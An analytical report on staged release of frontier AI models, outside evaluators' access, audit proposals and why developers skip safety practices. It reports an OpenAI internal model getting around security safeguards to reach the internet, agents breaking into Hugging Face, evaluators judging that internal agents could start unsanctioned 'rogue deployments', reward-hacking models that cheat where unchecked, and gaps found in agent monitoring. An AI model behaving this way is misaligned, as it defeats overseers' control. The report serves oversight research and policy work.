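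In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that GPT-2 was harmless but that the concern was "highly reasonable" at the time. That seems fair, since nobody had much experience with how people would use such a model. The lack of misuse does not show that staging prevented any, because the full model also turned out to be fairly harmless once everyone had it.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. In tests, the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, and wrote working attacks that used them. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), it combined four flaws to break out of a browser's protective barriers, a task that would typically take experts months. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training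 asked it to spend the night finding ways into other computers, and had complete attacks by morning.

Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It expected other developers' models to gain similar abilities soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

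Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using it and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

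The partners found flaws quickly. Mozilla reported using the model to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). People could no longer verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as the model found them. In June, the company invited about 150 more organisations, which first had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

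On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking or sensitive biology. It gave a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

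It is unclear whether this was real staging or a launch with a nine-week delay. In April Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its published account of tests and risks, that it was developing models for general access along with the safeguards they would need. So it had always planned a general release, but apparently only if the safeguards were good enough. The head start was still incomplete at the June release, since Anthropic had described a backlog of unpatched flaws only 18 days earlier. The company was relying mainly on Fable 5's safeguards to keep attackers from exploiting those flaws.

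Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. This counts in the company's favour, because it did more than it had promised. It also means that a general release in April would not have broken the policy.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", much as critics had accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2. The charge is less convincing this time because outside organisations such as Mozilla were able to use the model and patch the flaws it found, whereas critics in 2019 could not test the full GPT-2 themselves.

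### The users Anthropic did not select

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They were still using it regularly two weeks later, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the breach. The group provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence.

One member of the group worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The members then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they knew about Anthropic's past practices from information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

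The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" and had found no sign that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment. Nobody reported a theft of weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off, but only once it knew about them. The phrase "a report" suggests that its own monitoring had not caught them.

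David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. For example, if each of 2,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 86%. Lindner also asserted that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond how easy this breach was.

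An uninvited user does little harm in a stage meant to find ordinary faults, and may even find some, but one hostile user is enough to defeat a stage meant to keep a hacking tool away from attackers. Anthropic was trying to keep attackers out, but someone could get in with just the contractor's login and a predictable address.

Better controls were possible with existing methods. A developer can approve each person for each model separately, accept logins only from registered devices and raise an alarm when someone uses a model they don't need for their work. Even at SL1, its lowest security level, RAND expects companies to give staff only the access they need. Anthropic decided which contractors to connect to its models and on what terms, although The Next Web describes the breach as a failure of the contractor's security as much as of Anthropic's.

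### How developers handle the other stages

Anthropic still releases restricted and public versions of the same class of model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this split "reasonable while security teams continue their work". It lets Anthropic offer different abilities to users with different needs, such as a hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger. The public version's filters are the weak point, because a user who gets past them may have much of the restricted version's abilities.

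Developers differ in when they publish their evidence. Anthropic released a system card for Mythos Preview although the public could not use the model. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, while xAI launched Grok 4 without one. A company may finish testing before it finishes writing, so a late document does not prove that the tests were late. But if the document is published after the release, outsiders who find a mistake in the tests can no longer influence the decision to release.

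Evidence can stop the release of an open-weight model only if it comes before the weights are published. Meta tried an intermediate step in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. Meta could not get the weights back, unlike Anthropic, which could still shut out its uninvited users.

A developer can instead offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, if at all. Before publishing them, it can also remove the safeguards itself, as others will, and test the result. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This is a sensible test because it measures what others could turn the model into, but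 it cannot account for better retraining methods invented after the release.

Most early schemes for staged release began with outside users and left out internal deployment. Before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, the first such review it had arranged, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic also describes a less visible danger, that an AI with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with its decisions or alter the results of safety research.

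The model passed the review, and staff used early versions for six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic later disclosed that these versions had taken a few problematic actions and that, late in its evaluations, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. A day is enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but rare misbehaviour may appear only after many people have used the model for real work.

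Even limited internal use can harm outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and one of the two models behind them was unreleased. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Safety checks that started at public release would have come too late in both cases.

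### Anthropic's release pause and 14-day wait

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he explains that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause lasts until the classifiers improve, and is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model.

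This is stronger evidence of real staging than the June release, because Anthropic found a weakness and delayed planned launches. Outsiders could more easily judge the eventual decision to resume if the company published the standard and its test results.

Staff can still use a new model while its general release is paused. If they do, the gap between the models inside the company and those the public can examine will grow for as long as the pause lasts. Anthropic partly addressed this by also limiting its staff's use of one frontier model.

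Its other new measure applies directly to internal use. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. It is a small step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human guidance. Amodei wants a law to impose a much longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A government agency could extend the wait.

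Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what these waits would achieve. The post comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Its median estimates are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
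| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second delay is probably longer because the waits add up over successive models. The estimates are very uncertain and assume that developers keep applying the wait as AI speeds up its own development. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement. A rule that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, might cause less delay, because a company could make many small improvements without triggering it.

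A waiting period counts as a release stage only if something found during it can extend it. Amodei's proposed law would help, because companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began using a new frontier model internally, and the government could block that use. Anthropic could achieve much the same for its own 14-day waiting period by stating in advance which findings would make it wait longer.

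## Giving outside evaluators access

Developers decide whether to release a model based on evidence that the public mostly cannot see. If an outside evaluator also examines that evidence, the public no longer has to rely on the developer's word alone, though it does have to trust the evaluator.

How much an evaluator can find out and pass on depends on five things:

- which version of a model they can examine, from the finished product back to checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training
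- how deep they can look, from sending prompts as a customer would to reading the model's private reasoning or inspecting its weights
- what non-public information they get, such as training data, monitoring records and interviews with staff
- how long they have
- what they may publish, and whether the developer can edit, redact or block it

Weakness in one aspect of access can cancel out strength in the others. For example, an evaluator who spends a year inside a company but isn't allowed to publish anything helps only the company.

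### A ten-day test and an eleven-week assessment

Outside evaluators usually run a short test before a model is released. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and that the GPT-5 tests covered areas such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

METR did two unpaid assessments at Anthropic in 2026, one short and one long. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed how well it could do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then examined how much AI was speeding up research across the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describe how METR's staff worked at Anthropic.

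| | Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Assessment of Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One model, before release | Records on several models, some never released |
| Depth | Prompts through Anthropic's servers, with the model's reasoning visible | No direct use of the unreleased models |
| Non-public information | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Benchmark scores, training metrics, figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, a private risk report and about 15 interviews |
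| Time | 10 business days | 11 weeks, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff |
| Right to publish | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text | METR chose its conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

The longer assessment gave METR far more information but less contact with the models. Brinsa reports that METR had not asked to run the unreleased ones. This arrangement suited the question, because a company's records are better evidence of its pace of research than a model's answers are. One of the most useful facts was the date each model became available to most employees, which nobody can learn from public launches.

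Even the short test relied mainly on figures that Anthropic supplied, and METR ran only a few evaluations of its own. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and model access to test rigorously.

### Problems that a finished model can hide

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models, because a test of the final version can miss problems that arose earlier. If training rewards a model for cheating on programming tasks and the developer later trains it to stop, the final model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat only where nobody checks. An evaluator with the checkpoints and training records could see when the cheating started and what the developer did about it.

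METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether training suppresses evidence of worse misalignment. Apollo Research (2026) points out that models' growing ability to recognise tests is another reason for deeper access.

Apollo concedes that a developer understands its own training runs better than any visitor, but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, takes different skills from building models. One outside team could develop those skills and use them at several companies, though this works only if many developers take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outsiders can bring specialised expertise but says they cannot replace internal safety work.

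In short exercises inside AI companies, outside evaluators have already found problems that they could not have found by testing a finished model. In March 2026, a METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported the same kind of result at OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*. The flaws were in the companies' monitoring rather than in a model, and the companies could fix them regardless of what the evaluators published.

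### Audits modelled on other industries

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such one-off arrangements into regular audits. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, and cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

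The proposal's main comparison is with company accounts, consumer products and food, which all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI. Confidentiality has not prevented such scrutiny, since companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under strict terms.

Because audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

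| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
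| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, taking still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, while ruling out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The first two levels therefore mostly need to be adopted, while the last two still need research. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as wide access to internal data, but covered only one question.

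An audit's findings can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The proposal would have findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. It would also make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors, as already happens with accountants in the United States.

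Many of the contributors work at organisations that might carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo and the research group Transluce, so some of them have a stake in the demand. A more serious problem is that AI auditors lack the settled rules that accountants audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make standardised claims about losing control of AI and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. This weakens an auditor's overall verdict on safety much more than it weakens simpler checks of what a company did.

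### METR's pilot with four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what non-public information to disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

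METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down.

Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR still lists several concessions:

- Any company could leave silently until it had approved non-public information for the report.
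- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- Companies saw a draft a week before publication, although METR did not ask for their approval.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions.
- It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

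Silent exit is the most damaging of these. Suppose ten companies start the process and the three with the most embarrassing findings leave. Readers would see seven fairly reassuring cases and not know about the other three. The four named companies all stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and left.

METR says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. This disclosure is useful because it lets readers allow for the bias. METR's concessions may also have been necessary to get four rival companies to take part, since no law required them to.

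### The White House Accord

Access became part of a wider political promise on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

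Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

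The third layer goes further than the Seoul commitments, which did not require companies to involve outsiders, but the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company is still partly policing itself if it chooses its own evaluator and decides what that evaluator may see.

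### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Earlier in September, Amodei had pledged more specifically that Anthropic would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. This would let them check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on other developers to grant the same kind of access.

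On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also notes.

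Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The comparison with bank supervisors overstates METR's power, because a supervisor works for a government that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

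Money is less of a problem, because METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's leverage comes from controlling access, because it could decline to invite a harsh critic back. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The lack of a veto in those terms answers part of the criticism, but the point about authority still holds.

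Embedded evaluators also give attackers another way into a company's systems. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that let them use public models, and in the other, they probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on its own machines, where it can control and log what they open, but it then also controls the tools they use to examine it.

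### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms and the objections to them.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR's staff spent on their assessment at Anthropic. They will test four claims about subversion, in which models covertly work against their developers' intentions: that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.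 For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring records, which is the kind of access Apollo's argument about training runs supports.

METR's first assessment will cover misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards wanted behaviour. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

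The agreements fall short of employee-level access because they limit what each assessor may examine. An employee who noticed something odd in another training run could ask about it or look at the records, but an assessor whose agreement covers one run may not be allowed to. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but he thinks the agreements look like a retreat from Altman's pledge, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as keeping its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz accepts is plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge. It also calls the agreements a first phase, so it may widen access later.

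The publishing terms are better than the scope. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

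### When the developer redacts the evidence

METR's November report on Anthropic shows what an evaluator with access can achieve when it cannot freely publish the evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

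The public still learned something that Anthropic had not disclosed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator who had seen only the public version could not have made this correction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

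Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. They can see its analysis of benchmark scores, which gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. But they cannot see much of the evidence METR used to choose between those assumptions, or to estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

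Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check but gave the same justification. This is plausible, because a detailed account of what makes Anthropic's research faster would help its rivals. It also suits Anthropic that no outsider except METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

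However, the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether, and Anthropic redacted nothing. But these METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less to reveal. An evaluator with deeper access sees more secrets, which gives the developer more reason to redact.

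Cotra proposes making the evidence itself public, since people cannot build safety standards on judgments they cannot examine. That seems right for incidents and test results, which other developers could learn from, but it is harder to ask a company to publish its best research methods. For those, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator with the same access could also check the first one's reasoning without publishing any secrets.

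### Developers that offer less access

Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of most other developers in giving evaluators access. Google and Meta joined METR's pilot and signed the White House Accord, but METR's published list of embedded exercises includes none at either company. xAI also signed and has given METR free access to models, but METR lists no joint evaluation of an xAI model. These gaps are only suggestive, since a company may work with other evaluators or share information privately with a government.

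METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team in 2025 without the companies' involvement. Because anyone can download the weights of many of these models, evaluators can examine them more deeply than most American models, for as long as they like, and publish whatever they find. But they can't learn from the weights how the company trained the model, what its staff saw during testing or which more capable models it already uses internally.

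## Cost, capacity and incentives as explanations

A developer might leave a known safety practice unused because it costs too much, because the company lacks people who can carry it out, or because the company would pay for a benefit that mostly goes to others.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Companies adopt the dearest practices least | Cheap practices go unused too |
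| Capacity | Large, rich companies do best | Smaller companies beat much larger ones |
| Incentives | Adoption moves when laws, rivals or publicity move | Adoption ignores these changes, or moves without them |

All three explanations could be partly true, and each may fit some practices better than others. Companies may also doubt that a practice works, but testing that explanation requires different evidence.

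The burden of a safety practice can be money, delay or lost convenience, and the amount of each varies between practices. A data centre that could resist attacks by the most capable states would cost tens of billions of dollars. A waiting period before a release needs no new equipment, but a rival may launch first. Keeping researchers away from a model's weights takes little money or time to set up, but it slows many small tasks for as long as the rule lasts.

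### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026. It now plans to start in January, at least six weeks late, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision.

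*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project's estimate is much smaller. Lifland reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic is doing smaller-scale research in the meantime, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

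These estimates are compatible because they measure different things. A product that arrives several weeks late can lose customers even if the company's research has hardly slowed. The AI Futures Project's figure also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic hopes for, better security and alignment when training starts. The delay could be worth much more than two or three days if the company uses the six weeks well, but may be worth only that much if it uses them badly.

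Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models for users) teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others from the same teams indefinitely. This may be the larger sacrifice, since these employees are not improving the next model while they do this work. It is hard to say how much larger without knowing how many people those teams had.

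Some readers suspected that the delay barely set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had evidence about Anthropic's schedule, but the suspicion is reasonable because a delay sets a company back only if it displaces other work.

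Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. This is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because the company had been listed for only 11 days and newly listed shares can rise for many reasons. But it makes it harder for a developer to argue that shareholders would never tolerate a delay of this length.

So a leading developer can accept a delay of six weeks, but that doesn't show it could accept a year, because a year is longer than the lead any of the American companies has over the others.

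### Cheap measures that companies leave out

Cost explains the lack of SL5 data centres well. It does much worse with the measures that mainly require a decision and a few salaries. In their study of safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues looked for several of these:

| Measure | Highest score | How the other companies did |
|---|---|---|
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight of the twelve scored zero |
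| Internal audit of AI risk management | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored zero |
| A central team that coordinates risk management | Nvidia, 50% | Nine scored zero |
| A protected way for staff to raise concerns | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Microsoft and xAI scored 75%; nobody else scored above 25% |

If money were the main obstacle, companies should score much higher on governance than on risk treatment, which includes security, but the median scores were almost equal. The comparison is limited because the study graded documents, and an expensive security system is as easy to describe as a committee. Still, a company that wanted a better score could improve its governance section much sooner than it could improve security at its data centres.

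GovAI found similar omissions in the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. GovAI thinks both would have cost relatively little and made the company noticeably more accountable.

The Future of Life Institute lists improvements that it says companies could make with "relatively modest effort". For example, Google DeepMind could appoint an executive risk officer, and OpenAI could stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks. In the same list, the institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pledges to pause. That is a large request, because a pause could be the most expensive thing a developer ever does.

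Even inexpensive measures have drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Giving another executive the authority to block a launch takes some power away from the chief executive. Under OpenAI's framework, "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and Anthropic's policy at the time of the study likewise gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Specific promises also create legal exposure, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Cost can still explain why companies don't adopt these measures if it includes lost discretion, but the explanation is then no longer about whether they have the money.

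### Do bigger companies do better?

On capacity, the prediction is that Google, Meta and Microsoft should be well ahead, because they already have lawyers, auditors and large security departments. The scores don't show that:

| Company | Governance | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% |
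| Amazon | 21% | 23% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% |

The five large, long-established technology companies (Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Google) average 19% on governance, compared with 25% for the other seven companies. Without G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, the other six still average about 23%.

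With help from a small non-profit, G42, a company outside the leading group, wrote a better governance section than Google DeepMind did. This suggests that companies without the capacity to write such policies themselves may be able to get the expertise from outside.

Google DeepMind's 12% is also hard to explain by a lack of staff, because an earlier version of its framework named three internal councils that would take part in safety decisions. The next version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", but the councils may well still exist. If so, the low score reflects a choice about what to publish, and keeping the names would have required no money or expertise.

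Size seems to help more with risk treatment, where the giants average 22% and the others 19%. Amazon got the highest score of all for protecting weights, 74%, after describing its security in nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. A company that already sells secure cloud storage has much of this in place. Microsoft came next among the scores that Stelling and colleagues single out, with 49%. But xAI scored zero, having written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and a company that can build some of the world's largest data centres could presumably have added a page of detail. (Meta's 10% is less telling, since it was giving away the weights of its Llama models.)

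Limited capacity seems a more convincing explanation for the companies with the lowest scores. Magic and Cohere, two of the smaller companies in that group, each scored 12% or less on both governance and risk treatment. The six Seoul signatories that published no framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, all of which have far fewer resources than Google. A start-up with a few hundred employees may have nobody whose job is to write a framework. Magic and Cohere each wrote one, however, so the work is harder for small companies but still possible.

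### Security specialists and qualified evaluators

Even a well-funded company cannot always hire the people it needs quickly. Anthropic can move 100 engineers out of model training, but engineers who know how to run thousands of chips efficiently don't necessarily have counter-espionage skills. With retraining, they can help build access controls and monitoring tools, but they are less useful for vetting staff or judging what a foreign intelligence service might try. GovAI notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, emphasised how much effort even the company's existing protections had taken.

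Outside evaluators are even scarcer. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that it could not submit all its risk reports to outside review because no well-established organisations could do the work. GovAI replied that a promise to hire such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

Events since then have supported GovAI's position, because Anthropic and OpenAI both found outside evaluators within nine months. Evaluators were therefore scarce partly because they had few customers.

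Capacity is still a constraint, though. Giving each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would take 54 people who understand frontier models well enough to catch their developers' mistakes. Many of these people already work for the developers. If all nine companies asked for a team next month, some would have to wait, and those companies could truthfully say that capacity was the reason.

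### A developer's private calculation

Incentives matter when the company that pays for a safeguard gets only part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs a developer $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage point. The expected benefit to society is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

The expected benefit to society is five times the measure's cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost business and damage to its own property, its own expected benefit is $100 million, half the cost. A company that cares only about profit would therefore not adopt the measure.

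More generally, such a company adopts the measure if:

s × d × H > C

Here s is the share of the harm that the company would bear, d is the reduction in the yearly chance of the harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the yearly cost. In the example, the company needs to bear more than 20% of the harm before the measure pays. Liability, fines and rivals' behaviour each change the result in a different way:

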